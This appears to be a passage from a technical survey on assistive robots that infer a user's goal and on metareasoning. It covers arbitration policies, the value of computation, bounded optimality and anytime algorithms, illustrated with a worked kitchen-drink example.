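Javdani and colleagues' 2017 work added two experiments. One tested the feeding task described at the start with 23 people. Early help was again faster than blending, and this time people also ranked it higher.

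People liked early help with feeding but not with grasping, partly because the hard part of feeding came at the start, when the robot had the least information about which bite they wanted. The predict-then-act controller took nearly half a minute on average to reach the confidence level it needed to help, which was too late for that part. In the grasping task, early help probably took over movements that people could manage comfortably, so they noticed the loss of control more than the time they saved.

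This explanation fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding about hard tasks, but the two experiments used different people and set-ups, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from difficulty and how much from when the difficulty arose. A better test would have the same people do two versions of one task, one with the hard part at the start and the other with it at the end. If timing explains the change, blending should do much better when the hard part comes last.

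Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people for the third experiment, a gift-wrapping task. The person and the robot each had work to do on the same boxes but could not both work on one box at once. Here the robot controlled only its own arm, and it had to choose a box that the person was not about to use.

Suppose the probabilities that a person will reach for boxes A, B and C are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. A robot that avoids only the most likely box, A, may well choose B and get in the person's way 40% of the time. A robot that considers all three probabilities chooses C, if the boxes are otherwise equally convenient, and gets in the way 15% of the time. In the experiment, people spent less time in collision with the robot, and less time idle, when it considered all the probabilities than when it acted only on its top prediction. Completion times were mixed, so it isn't clear that they also worked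 faster.

### When the robot learns from its own movements

A robot that helps early is especially likely to wrongly count its own movements as evidence of the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues attribute this error to a common shortcut in goal prediction.

For each goal, the shortcut compares the best path from the arm's starting point to the goal with one that passes through the arm's present position. If the second path is much longer, the user is probably not heading for that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa use this method because it can work better than picking the nearest object. Someone reaching for a far tin may pass close to a near one, and the direction they came from shows that they are not stopping there. The calculation needs only the starting point and the present position, but it assumes that the user's commands moved the arm from one to the other.

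The robot's own movements can raise its belief about what the user wants. In the kitchen example, suppose the arm is midway between the tea and coffee tins, 20 centimetres from each. With juice ruled out, the robot's belief is 0.53 for tea and 0.47 for coffee. The robot then moves the arm 5 centimetres towards the tea, without the user touching the joystick. The path to the tea through this new position is still 20 centimetres long, but the path to the coffee is now 5 + 25 = 30 centimetres, a detour of 10 centimetres. If each 10 centimetres of detour makes a path about 2.7 times less probable, the robot's belief in tea rises to 0.75. After the robot moves another 5 centimetres, it reaches 0.89.

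The remedy is to calculate the probability of the user's inputs instead of the arm's path:

P(inputs | goal) = P(u₁ | x₁, goal) × P(u₂ | x₂, goal) × …

Each u is one of the user's inputs, and each x is the state of the arm when the user gave it. The robot still needs to know where the arm is, because a push to the right means something different depending on which side of the coffee tin the arm is on. But the robot no longer treats how the arm got there as evidence. In the example, its belief in tea stays at 0.53 until the user gives an input, and a push to the right makes coffee more likely.

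Javdani and colleagues' remedy also relies on a simplifying assumption, that people steer without knowing the robot is helping. A person who notices the help may let the arm drift for a while to see where it goes, and the robot learns nothing from that.

### How much control, and at what point

If confidence depends on distance, the robot takes more control as the arm approaches the predicted goal. Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, call this a positive policy and argue that it considers only uncertainty about which object the user wants. That uncertainty may shrink as the arm gets close, but small errors in the robot's sensors and motors matter more. An error of a few centimetres makes little difference to the direction of travel from across the table, but up close it can make the robot miss a bolt. Other researchers have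 therefore proposed the opposite, a negative policy, where the robot begins with most of the control and hands it to the user on the way.

Li and colleagues combine the two ideas by multiplying two confidences:

α = confidence in the goal × confidence in the robot's own accuracy

The first factor rises as the arm approaches the target, and the second falls. With invented figures, the product might be 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.29 far away, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 halfway there and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 near the target. The robot's share of control rises and then falls, so they call the policy bell-shaped.

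They tested the three policies on a robot arm that had to bring a screwdriver to one of six bolts. In simulations, they made the robot head for the wrong bolt for up to 10 seconds and shifted its estimate of the bolt's position by up to 10 centimetres. With any error in position, the positive policy succeeded less than 20% of the time. The arm went to where the robot thought the bolt was and got stuck there, because the robot had taken all the control but had no further movement to make. This is the second exception in Dragan and Srinivasa's proof. The negative and bell-shaped policies still succeeded every time, except when the robot pursued the wrong bolt for the full 10 seconds.

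Ten people then ran 370 trials with a real arm. The robot pursued the wrong bolt for the first 5 or 10 seconds, and its position estimate was off by 1 or 3 centimetres. The bell-shaped policy had the highest success rate, about 6% above the negative policy on average, and people rated it best. The positive policy's success rate was as low as 37% in two of the four conditions.

The negative policy gives the most help at the start. Li and colleagues found that it was generally the most helpful of the three, measured by how much the robot's contribution pointed towards the true target, and the quickest in simulations where both kinds of error were small. But with real people it was much slower than the bell-shaped policy, and it conflicted most with what they were trying to do. Li and colleagues suggest that the person and the robot were competing for control of the arm, because the robot's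 straight path felt unnatural to someone following a curved one.

This is evidence against committing early to one goal, but the experiment did not test acting early on the probabilities of all the possible goals. The robot always pursued a single bolt, and by design it was the wrong one at first. A robot that averaged over all six bolts could have moved towards the group without choosing one. The experiment also left out much of the difficulty of steering a robot, since people did not have to control depth. Dragan and Srinivasa's results suggest that people tolerate more interference when a task is hard.

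None of these policies allows for a goal that is missing from the robot's list. In the earlier cocoa example, the probability of coffee rose to 0.96 although the user wanted cocoa. Suppose the robot bases its share of control on its belief, as in one of the rules that Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) examine in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*:

robot's share = (N × P − 1) / (N − 1)

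N is the number of goals on the list and P is the probability of the leading one. The robot's share of control is 0 when all goals are equally likely and 1 when one goal is certain. In the kitchen example, where the probability of tea is 0.45, the share is 0.175. In the cocoa example it is 0.94, so the robot has almost full control of the arm and is moving it toward the coffee.

Zurek and colleagues instead ask how well the leading goal explains the user's movements in absolute terms. As in the work by Bobu and colleagues on missing goals, the robot estimates β, the number that sets how reliably the person takes the easiest route. Let E be how much more the user's path costs than the best path to the goal, t the number of time steps so far and k the number of dimensions in each movement command. The estimate is:

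β = t × k / (2 × (λ + E))

The constant λ stops β from becoming huge when the user's path is nearly perfect. Dividing E by the number of steps matters because small inefficiencies add up over time. The robot's share of control is 1 − 1/β when β is above 1, and zero otherwise. With 20 steps and seven dimensions, and ignoring λ, an excess cost of 10 gives a β of 7, so the robot takes 86% of the control. At an excess cost of 70 or more, it takes none.

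Eleven people controlled a simulated arm with this method, with ordinary distance-based blending, and with no help. When the goal was on the robot's list, the new method did about as well as blending, and both made the task easier. When the goal was missing, the new method left control to the person, so people made fewer errors and needed less effort than with blending, and did about as well as with no help. In one task, people had to pour from a cup, a skill the robot lacked. Blending produced the most efficient movements in that task, but Zurek and colleagues noticed that it was pulling people to the wrong place and preventing them from pouring.

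The robot could help with each new task after five demonstrations of it, and only then did people rate its help on those tasks highly. However, the robot can mistake a very clumsy user with an ordinary goal for someone with a new one, so it may stop helping the people who need it most. A robot that acts on its whole belief, averaging over its list of goals, will also help with the wrong thing if the user's goal is not on the list, as Zurek and colleagues point out.

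### Letting the user take over quickly

People complained that early help with grasping made them feel less in control, so it matters how fast a robot gives up control. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a different setting, where a robot carried out a task by itself and a person corrected it when it went wrong. In the standard method the person takes over completely during a correction, but in *BlenDAgger* the robot keeps contributing. Its share of control falls when the person's command differs from its own, when the situation is unlike its training data or when the person pushes hard.

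In simulated coffee-making, the median time from the start of a correction until the arm closely followed the person's command was 0.15 seconds with a complete takeover, 0.20 seconds with the paper's adaptive blending and 1.15 seconds with a fixed half-and-half mix. Adaptive blending gave control back almost as fast as a takeover, even though participants in the user study supplied on average less than half of the blended command while correcting the robot.

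In that study, 14 novices either put a can in a cupboard or scooped almonds into a bag. They finished faster with blending and spent less time correcting the robot. Smith and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 13 for the difference in time, meaning that the data were 13 times as likely if the methods differed as if they did not. The evidence was inconclusive on perceived workload and willingness to intervene, and it favoured no difference in how smooth the corrections felt. But the robot had no list of goals and was not trying to infer one, so the results apply to mixing commands, not to deciding to help before the goal is clear.

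### Many possible goals, and the use of habits

The experiments so far involved a few objects within reach, but there are far more possible goals in a home. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) object that methods that infer the user's current goal help only once they have narrowed down the likely goals, which can leave no time to act when there are many possibilities.

The objection is strong against predict-then-act but weaker against hindsight optimization, which can help sooner if some action suits many of the goals. But someone who has just stood up could want any of a hundred things in different rooms, so there may be no such action. Patel and Chernova also point out that an assistant that starts with the same probabilities for everyone cannot use the time of day to predict that a particular person will want coffee at 8 a.m.

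An assistant can use the user's habits to set better starting probabilities. Suppose the user has had coffee on 80% of previous mornings, and tea or juice on 10% each. With the payoffs from the earlier table, boiling the kettle is worth 53 seconds before the user has moved, compared with about 37 if the three drinks were equally likely. If the user then takes a mug, which is still an ambiguous action, the probability of coffee rises to 0.84. That is enough to make grinding coffee, which helps with only one drink, very slightly better than boiling the kettle, at 57.9 seconds against 57.2.

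Some programs predict the user's next actions directly from past routines, without inferring a goal. Researchers had previously tested them on recordings, by checking whether the robot's choices matched what the person later did. Patel and Chernova tested two of them, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, in simulated households where the user reacted to the robot. One simulated user followed a script, and the other was a language model that could accept what the robot had done, undo it or move the object somewhere else.

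On recordings, the programs had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong actions and missed opportunities. With the language-model user, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. STREAK created so much extra work that the user's total number of actions rose by 160%. When a robot puts a bowl in the wrong place, it creates a situation it has not seen before, which makes another mistake more likely. The programs were also retrained every five days on data that included their own errors.

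This resembles the error of a robot arm that learns from its own movements, but a similar fix did not work here. When Patel and Chernova left the robot's rejected actions out of their system's training data, the share of actions it saved with the scripted user fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share it disrupted rose by 19.1. They suspect that without the robot's mistakes, the data looked less like the situations it would face. It appears that a robot has to ignore its own movements when inferring what someone wants but still needs a record of its mistakes to learn how to help.

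Their system, GAP, combines habits with goal inference. A language model groups past actions into goals such as making breakfast, and the system learns the usual steps and timing of each. It then infers the current goal from the user's actions, predicts which goals will come next and carries out steps that pass a confidence threshold. If the user undoes something, GAP does not try it again for a while.

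When a language model played the user, GAP saved 18% of the user's actions and disrupted 12%. With a scripted user, it saved 31% and disrupted 10%. A robot with perfect knowledge of the user's next moves would have saved only 44% and 51%, respectively, because users often do several things too quickly for a robot to get ahead of them. No real people took part, and every action counted equally, so we can't tell from these results whether people would welcome this help or feel that the robot was taking over their kitchen.

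Between a quarter and a third of GAP's actions prepared for something the user had not yet begun. With the language-model user, 53% of these were correct, compared with 62% of the actions that helped with the current goal. With the scripted user, the figures were 64% and 80%. Whether preparing early is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a wrong guess causes. Boiling a kettle unnecessarily wastes a little electricity, but if the robot puts away a bowl that someone still needs, they may have to search the house for it.

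## When is another step of thinking worth the delay?

An assistant can often choose a better action if it thinks for longer, but the user has to wait. If thinking took no time or other resources, the assistant should always do more of it. Someone who learns a result without using any resources can still take the action they would have taken anyway, so on average they cannot do worse. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the standard view that, in apparent exceptions, learning uses some overlooked resource, which the decision-maker has to weigh against the quality of the choice.

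*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this way of weighing computations to 1968. That year, Matheson applied to computation an existing theory about the value of information, and Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program's search. Good later used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included.

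Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* applied this thinking to programs that must act under time pressure. In one example, an intensive-care system calculates how likely it is that a patient has a condition that needs costly treatment. The longer it calculates, the more precise the probability becomes, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz illustrates the tradeoff with hypothetical curves, in which the net value of calculating rises to a peak and then falls. If the patient gets worse, a cruder method that gives a usable answer sooner may become the better choice.

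In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Russell and Wefald treated choosing what to compute as a decision problem. They defined the best computation as the one with the highest value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the utility lost by spending time computing.

### How to value a computation

Metareasoning means deciding which computations to run and when to stop. Hay and colleagues describe it as a metalevel decision process, which is an MDP about the program's own thinking. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the same description:

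- The states are the beliefs the program might hold.
- The actions are computations, plus one action that stops the thinking and does whatever now looks best in the world.
- Each computation has a cost, and stopping earns the expected value of the action taken.

Let U(b) be the expected value of the best action under belief b. Let V(b) be the expected value of doing as well as possible from b, whether by stopping or by thinking further. If computation c changes the belief from b to b′, the value of computation is:

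VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

The first term includes any further thinking that the result makes worthwhile, with its cost already subtracted.

Suppose the user in the kitchen carries the mug to one end of the counter. The assistant has not yet worked out what someone making each drink would do next, so its belief is still 0.45 for tea, 0.40 for coffee and 0.15 for juice. It can run a 3-second calculation that will change the belief to either (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) or (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), with equal chance. These two possibilities must average out to the present belief, because an assistant that knew which way a calculation would move its belief should already have moved it.

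A second 3-second calculation would settle whether the drink is tea or coffee, but leave the probability of juice at 0.15. The table shows the expected value, in seconds saved, of each action at every stage.

| Belief (tea, coffee, juice) | Boil the kettle | Steep tea | Grind coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | 49.5 | 3 | −4 |
| After one calculation: (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 49.5 | 45 | −46 |
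| or (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) | 49.5 | −39 | 38 |
| After two: (0.85, 0, 0.15) | 49.5 | 59 | −60 |
| or (0, 0.85, 0.15) | 49.5 | −60 | 59 |

The first calculation reduces the assistant's uncertainty, measured by entropy, by almost a quarter. But boiling the kettle is still the best action whatever the result, so the calculation has no value on its own. If the user loses one second for each second of waiting, the assistant has wasted 3 seconds of the user's time.

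After both calculations, the best action is worth 59, which is 9.5 more than boiling the kettle. The calculations take 6 seconds and each second of delay subtracts 1, so the net gain is 3.5. The formula gives the same answer. After the first calculation, V(b′) is 59 − 3 = 56, so the first calculation has a value of 56 − 49.5 − 3 = 3.5. If the user is in a hurry and each second of delay subtracts more than about 1.6, the assistant should boil the kettle at once.

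Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the delay each computation adds. In the kitchen, knowing the drink for certain would be worth 68 seconds, which is 18.5 more than boiling the kettle, so the value of perfect information is 18.5 seconds. Each computation takes 3 seconds, so the assistant should run at most about six on average.

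A single decision can take much longer than the average. In a case based on one from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal odds. A program choosing between them can simulate the second option to find out which. Suppose each simulation takes little enough time that the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. One success and one failure cancel out, so the program then has the same reason to continue as it had at the start. About 2% of the time, it is still undecided after ten simulations. It can therefore spend more time on a decision than the decision is worth without making a mistake at any stage.

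### The trouble with looking one computation ahead

To calculate V(b′), a program has to plan all its future thinking. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last, which replaces V(b′) with U(b′):

VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

In the kitchen example, this one-step value is 49.5 − 49.5 − 3 = −3 seconds, so the assistant boils the kettle immediately and misses the net gain of 3.5 seconds from running both calculations. If it had already run the first, it would run the second under the same rule, because the second gains 9.5 seconds and takes only 3.

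Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the program would keep thinking under this rule, it would also keep thinking under the best policy, so the rule can be wrong only by stopping too soon. They also prove that stopping is right if the program would stop under the rule both now and at every belief it could reach by thinking further. The kitchen example doesn't meet this condition, because under the rule the program would continue after the first calculation.

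Callaway and colleagues point out that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Otherwise it can fail, as their tornado example shows. An emergency manager uses weather simulations to decide whether to evacuate a city. Evacuating costs 1, and failing to evacuate before major damage costs 20, so the manager should evacuate if the probability of major damage is above 5%. The probability starts at 10%. One simulation without major damage lowers it to 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good, so a single simulation cannot improve the decision. A second such result lowers it to 3.3%, which makes staying the better choice.

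The shortcut can still be useful for choosing what to think about, even though Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that its assumption is "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello used the shortcut to choose which moves to explore. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Both programs scored positions the same way, but Russell and Wefald's explored significantly fewer of them.

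### Valuing several computations together

In the kitchen example, the simplest remedy is to treat the two calculations as a block that gains 9.5 seconds and takes 6. Hay and colleagues developed a systematic version, the "blinkered" policy. For each option, it considers any number of computations about that option while holding the value of the best alternative fixed. This splits one large problem into several small ones that a program can solve exactly. In a test with 25 options, the policy clearly outperformed the others, including the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

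The policy assumes that each computation affects the value of only one option. Goal inference breaks this assumption, because evidence that the user wants tea makes steeping more valuable and grinding less valuable. An assistant can still evaluate blocks of calculations, but it can't divide the problem as neatly by option.

Callaway and colleagues instead have a program learn from practice how much thinking is worth. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, starts from the fact that the gain from thinking lies somewhere between the gain from one computation and the gain from perfect information. It estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of three quantities, minus a multiple of the computation's cost:

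- the gain from this computation alone, which is 0 in the kitchen;
- the gain from knowing everything, which is 18.5;
- the gain from knowing everything about the question this computation addresses, which is 9.5 for tea against coffee.

The program tries different weights on many practice decisions and keeps those that earn the most after costs. If practice in the kitchen put all the weight on the third quantity and counted the cost twice, the estimate would be 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, which is correct. If the second calculation rarely settled anything, practice would shift weight towards the first quantity.

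In the first test, the program gathered up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. The learned policy never performed more than 5.2% below the best possible policy. It did 7% to 36% better than the one-step rule wherever the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence.

The other two tests were choosing among two to five options and planning a route through a tree of possible moves. The table shows the average reward minus the penalty for computing; for the planning test, this average is per move.

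| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Think as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.74 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Best possible | 0.660 | Not computed for larger trees |

Callaway and colleagues had to adapt the blinkered policy for planning because one reward can affect several routes. They also trained a general-purpose neural network on the task of choosing an option. It scored 0.58 despite at least five times as much training, so the three quantities seem to have made the problem much easier to learn.

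These are artificial problems in which the program has an exact model of how its computations behave. Hay and colleagues also tried a related method in a strong Go program on a small board. The program estimated how much further simulations could improve the next move, stopped when the estimate was too low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations available per move, it won 64% of games against the program's usual search. The advantage was largest for intermediate budgets. Stopping early led to poor moves when there were few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were many. Because the method changed both which moves the program simulated and when it stopped, the result does not show how much of the advantage came from stopping.

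### The cost of deciding whether to think

Most of these tests count the time spent computing but not the time spent choosing what to compute. In the kitchen example, the two calculations gain 3.5 seconds, so an assistant that takes 4 seconds to work this out would have done better to boil the kettle immediately. It could first consider whether working this out is worthwhile, but that would take time too.

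*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) makes this regress precise by treating metareasoning as an MDP whose states combine the state of the world with the state of the planning program. Solving this MDP is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem, but still appreciably harder, so the program has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning. Choosing how to divide that time is a further problem of the same kind. Setting up the metalevel problem may also require running the planner to the end, which would leave no decision to make about whether to keep planning.

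The regress is a serious objection to perfect metareasoning, but a program can stop it by applying a rule that takes little computation, without first deciding whether to apply it. Horvitz accepted in 1987 that programs would need fixed limits on metareasoning, set by experience or rules of thumb. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) expects that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, but says that some metareasoning can do better than either.

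Callaway and colleagues simulated the tornado problem and counted the time the manager spent choosing which weather simulation to run next. The manager had 24 hours and 10 or 30 cities to consider, and each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy needed a few thousandths of a second per choice. Even when the researchers counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, the policy had time for at most one fewer simulation, and it made better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly across the cities. They did not count the time spent learning the policy beforehand. A household assistant whose calculations take 3 seconds can spend much less time choosing among them than a manager whose simulations take hours.

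In Lin's experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid, and at every step it could either move or plan further. It estimated the value of planning by assuming that the next round would improve its cost estimates by no more than the last one had. When the agent could stay still while it planned, this method beat simpler rules, such as planning with a fixed probability at each step, even when those rules had been tuned for the task.

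In another grid, the wind blew the agent away from its destination while it planned. The best approach was to plan for one to three steps and then move. Lin's agent sometimes got stuck because the wind carried it to places it had never been. With no record of how useful planning was there, it planned again and the wind carried it further. Adding a wind that helped the agent recover made the method work much better. A user who keeps moving could cause the same trouble for an assistant that stops to think in every unfamiliar situation.

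### Hard problems and wrong estimates

Even without the regress, choosing computations well can be very difficult. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), analyse three versions of the problem:

- Dividing time among several solutions that improve with computing is NP-complete, even if the program knows exactly how fast each will improve.
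- Choosing which of several options to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if a single test reveals the value of each.
- Choosing tests to identify a hidden state, which is the closest of the three to inferring a goal, is PSPACE-hard.

As with Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDPs, no known method is always fast. One difficulty is that the best first step can depend on how many steps there is time for. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, a robot at the edge of a gap has to find out whether the gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, but if it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening for it to land.

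Conitzer and Sandholm say these results, which concern the hardest cases, are not an argument against metareasoning. In the kitchen, the assistant only has to compare stopping after zero, one or two calculations. Dividing time among several solutions also becomes easy if each one improves more and more slowly. But this is much like the condition that makes the one-step rule reliable, and Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often violate it, since many start with a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

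The assistant can also misjudge what thinking will achieve. Suppose it expects the two calculations to settle whether the user wants tea or coffee every time, but they do so only half the time and otherwise leave its belief unchanged. The calculations then save 4.75 seconds on average but take 6, so the assistant would do better not to think. When Lin tried predicting the effects of several rounds of planning instead of one, such errors accumulated and performance was poor. The one-step rule ignores some benefits of thinking but relies on fewer guesses.

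Thinking longer can hurt the user if their goal is missing from the assistant's list. The value of computation depends on the assistant's own belief, so the theory treats 59 as better than 49.5 even if that belief is badly wrong. Suppose the user wants cocoa, which the assistant has not considered. Boiling the kettle would save them 60 seconds, and steeping tea would waste 60. An assistant that acts at once boils the kettle, which helps with many goals, including cocoa. An assistant that thinks for 6 seconds, concludes that the user wants tea, and steeps it leaves them 126 seconds worse off than if it had acted at once.

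### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that the regress comes from trying to optimise each decision separately. On their reading, type II rationality requires the best possible deliberation for every decision, and finding it may take more computing than the decision itself. They propose bounded optimality instead, which requires the best program that a given machine can run:

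best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in the situations E that it will face. Any delay, including time spent deciding whether to think, affects V. The program does not have to calculate whether its own deliberation is worthwhile, so there is no regress. A machine can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the highest V.

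In the simplest case, each second of delay lowers the score by a fixed amount, and the designer has a set of ready-made procedures. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. In the kitchen, acting at once scores 49.5, running one calculation first scores 46.5, and running both calculations first scores 53. The designer can compare these scores in advance, so the assistant spends no time on the comparison while the user waits.

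A program may still need to decide when to think if situations vary. Suppose the calculations settle whether to make tea or coffee on half the mornings and change nothing on the others. Always running both calculations scores 48.25 on average, and always boiling the kettle scores 49.5. A program that takes half a second to recognise which kind of morning it is, and calculates only when that will help, scores 50.75. If recognising the kind of morning took more than 1.75 seconds, always boiling the kettle would be better.

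Russell and Subramanian also prove a limit on the loss from wrong estimates. If every procedure's estimated quality is within a given margin of the truth, choosing the one that looks best loses at most twice that margin. With a margin of 1 second, the assistant in the original example would still run both calculations, because that beats acting at once by 3.5 seconds. The full theorem allows for a further loss if the program has learned its procedures imperfectly. It holds only with high probability and assumes that situations stay like those in training.

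One test of the approach used a simulated mail sorter. Letters arrived at unpredictable times, and the sorter had to read each address before the next letter came. The best program ran a sequence of neural networks, starting with a fast, less accurate one, so that it had an answer ready if the next letter came early. At about six letters a minute, it performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

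The definition does not show how to find the best program for a harder task. Russell and Subramanian point out that some chess program must be the best that fits on a particular computer, but they cannot say which. They expect exact bounded optimality to be hard to achieve beyond simple programs, so they also propose a weaker standard. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex situations, it would do at least as well on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine.

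The best program also depends on which situations the designer includes in the average. In the kitchen example, running both calculations is best if each second of delay counts as one second lost for the user. If users are in more of a hurry than the designer assumed, and each second of delay counts as two, that program scores only 47, and an assistant that simply boils the kettle would serve them better.

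## How does an algorithm that can be interrupted know when to stop?

In the kitchen example, the assistant does best if it runs both of its 3-second calculations before helping. But the user may want help after four seconds, and if the calculations produce nothing until the end, the assistant would have nothing to offer. Anytime algorithms avoid this problem because a program can stop them at any moment and get an answer, which tends to improve the longer they run.

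*Decentralized Decision Making with Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2010) recounts that Dean and Boddy used the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 in their work on planning when the available time varies. Horvitz developed essentially the same idea in those years and called it flexible computation. Many ordinary methods already work this way. For instance, an average of random samples is rough after ten samples and much more accurate after a thousand.

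*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) distinguishes improvements in certainty, accuracy and specificity. An assistant's answer becomes more certain if it is more likely to name the right drink, more accurate if the belief behind it moves closer to what an exact calculation would give, and more specific if it changes from "a hot drink" to "tea". Knowing only that the user wants "a hot drink" is enough to justify boiling the kettle.

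### Algorithms that must know their time limit

Zilberstein also separates interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm has a usable answer whenever the program stops it. A contract algorithm must be given its total running time before it starts, and it may produce nothing useful if it stops early.

Contract algorithms are easier to build, because a program that knows the total time can divide it sensibly among its parts. Consider an assistant that has t seconds, spends the first x seconds inferring the goal and uses the rest to plan its help. The quality of each part starts at zero and rises towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly:

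inference quality = 1 − exp(−λ₁ × x)

planning quality = 1 − exp(−λ₂ × (t − x))

Here λ₁ and λ₂ set how fast each part improves. If the overall quality is the sum of the two, Zilberstein shows that the best division is:

x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂ × t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the assistant should spend 0.8 seconds on inference if it has 1 second in total, and 2.5 seconds if it has 6. An assistant that expects 6 seconds but gets only 1 will therefore still be inferring the goal when its time runs out, and will have no plan.

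A program can turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly, doubling the time limit on each run and keeping the latest finished answer. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the user interrupts just before 15 seconds, the program has to use the answer from the 4-second run, so the user has waited almost 15 seconds for an answer that a single run could have given in 4. The slowdown approaches a factor of four in the worst case but never exceeds it. If the user interrupts just after a run finishes, the factor is about two. Zilberstein reports that the slowdown was also about two in a system for diagnosing faulty equipment.

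### Setting quality against delay

To decide when to stop, a program needs to know how quickly its answer will improve and how much the delay will hurt. The first is the algorithm's performance profile, which describes how the quality of its answer depends on its running time. The second is part of a time-dependent utility function, U(q, t), which gives the value of an answer of quality q at time t. In the simplest case, the function separates into two parts:

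U(q, t) = value of an answer of quality q − cost of t seconds

The two calculations in the kitchen give the following profile, which shows how many seconds the best action saves the user. Each second of delay reduces that saving by one second.

| Time spent thinking | Value of the best action | Value after subtracting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 3 seconds | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 seconds | 59 | 53 |
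| 9 seconds | 59 | 50 |

The assistant should stop calculating after 6 seconds. If it has to act within 5 seconds, it should boil the kettle immediately, because the first calculation alone improves nothing.

The assistant may not know whether there is a deadline. Suppose the user might ask for help at 5 seconds and refuse to wait. If that happened, an assistant with an interruptible algorithm would boil the kettle, for a net value of 44.5. It should start thinking only if the chance of interruption is below about 41%. If its algorithm had no answer ready, the user would get no help and be 5 seconds worse off, so the assistant should start thinking only if the chance was below 6%.

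A fixed time limit works best when the program can predict both the harm from delay and the algorithm's progress. Zilberstein recommends interruptible algorithms for settings where events are hard to predict, such as intensive care or motorway driving. Helping a user who is moving around a kitchen is probably closer to these cases than to playing chess, where the position stays the same while the program computes.

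An algorithm can stop early without giving a much worse answer. In Zilberstein's robot simulation, a planner that refined a rough route found one only about 10% longer than the shortest, in about 30% of the time a standard search took to finish. How much the route improved with more planning time also depended on how accurately the robot's vision had identified obstacles.

### Checking progress along the way

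A profile gives the expected progress, but a particular run may go faster or slower. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, have the program check the quality of its answer as it runs, and decide each time whether to stop. Let q′ be the quality after another interval Δt. The value of being at quality q at time t is then:

V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and E[V(q′, t + Δt)]

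The first quantity is the value of stopping now, and the second is the expected value of continuing and then deciding well at later checks. The program computes V backwards from the last possible moment using dynamic programming, which avoids the mistake of looking only one computation ahead. The designer can do this calculation in advance, so the assistant only has to look up "stop" or "continue" for each time and quality.

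The kitchen example can illustrate this if we change it so that each 3-second calculation has an even chance of settling whether the drink is tea or coffee, and otherwise changes nothing. The assistant can run up to three calculations. Once it has settled the question, it should stop, because more thinking would only add delay. The table shows what it should do if the question is still open.

| Time so far | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
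|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 43.5 | 45.25 |
| 3 seconds | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| 0 seconds | 49.5 | 52.6 |

After 6 seconds, a third calculation leads to a net value of either 50 or 40.5, which averages 45.25. After 3 seconds, a second calculation leads to either 53 or this 45.25. Working back to the start in the same way shows that the whole plan is worth 52.6. Without checking, the assistant's best plan is to run exactly one calculation, which is worth 51.25.

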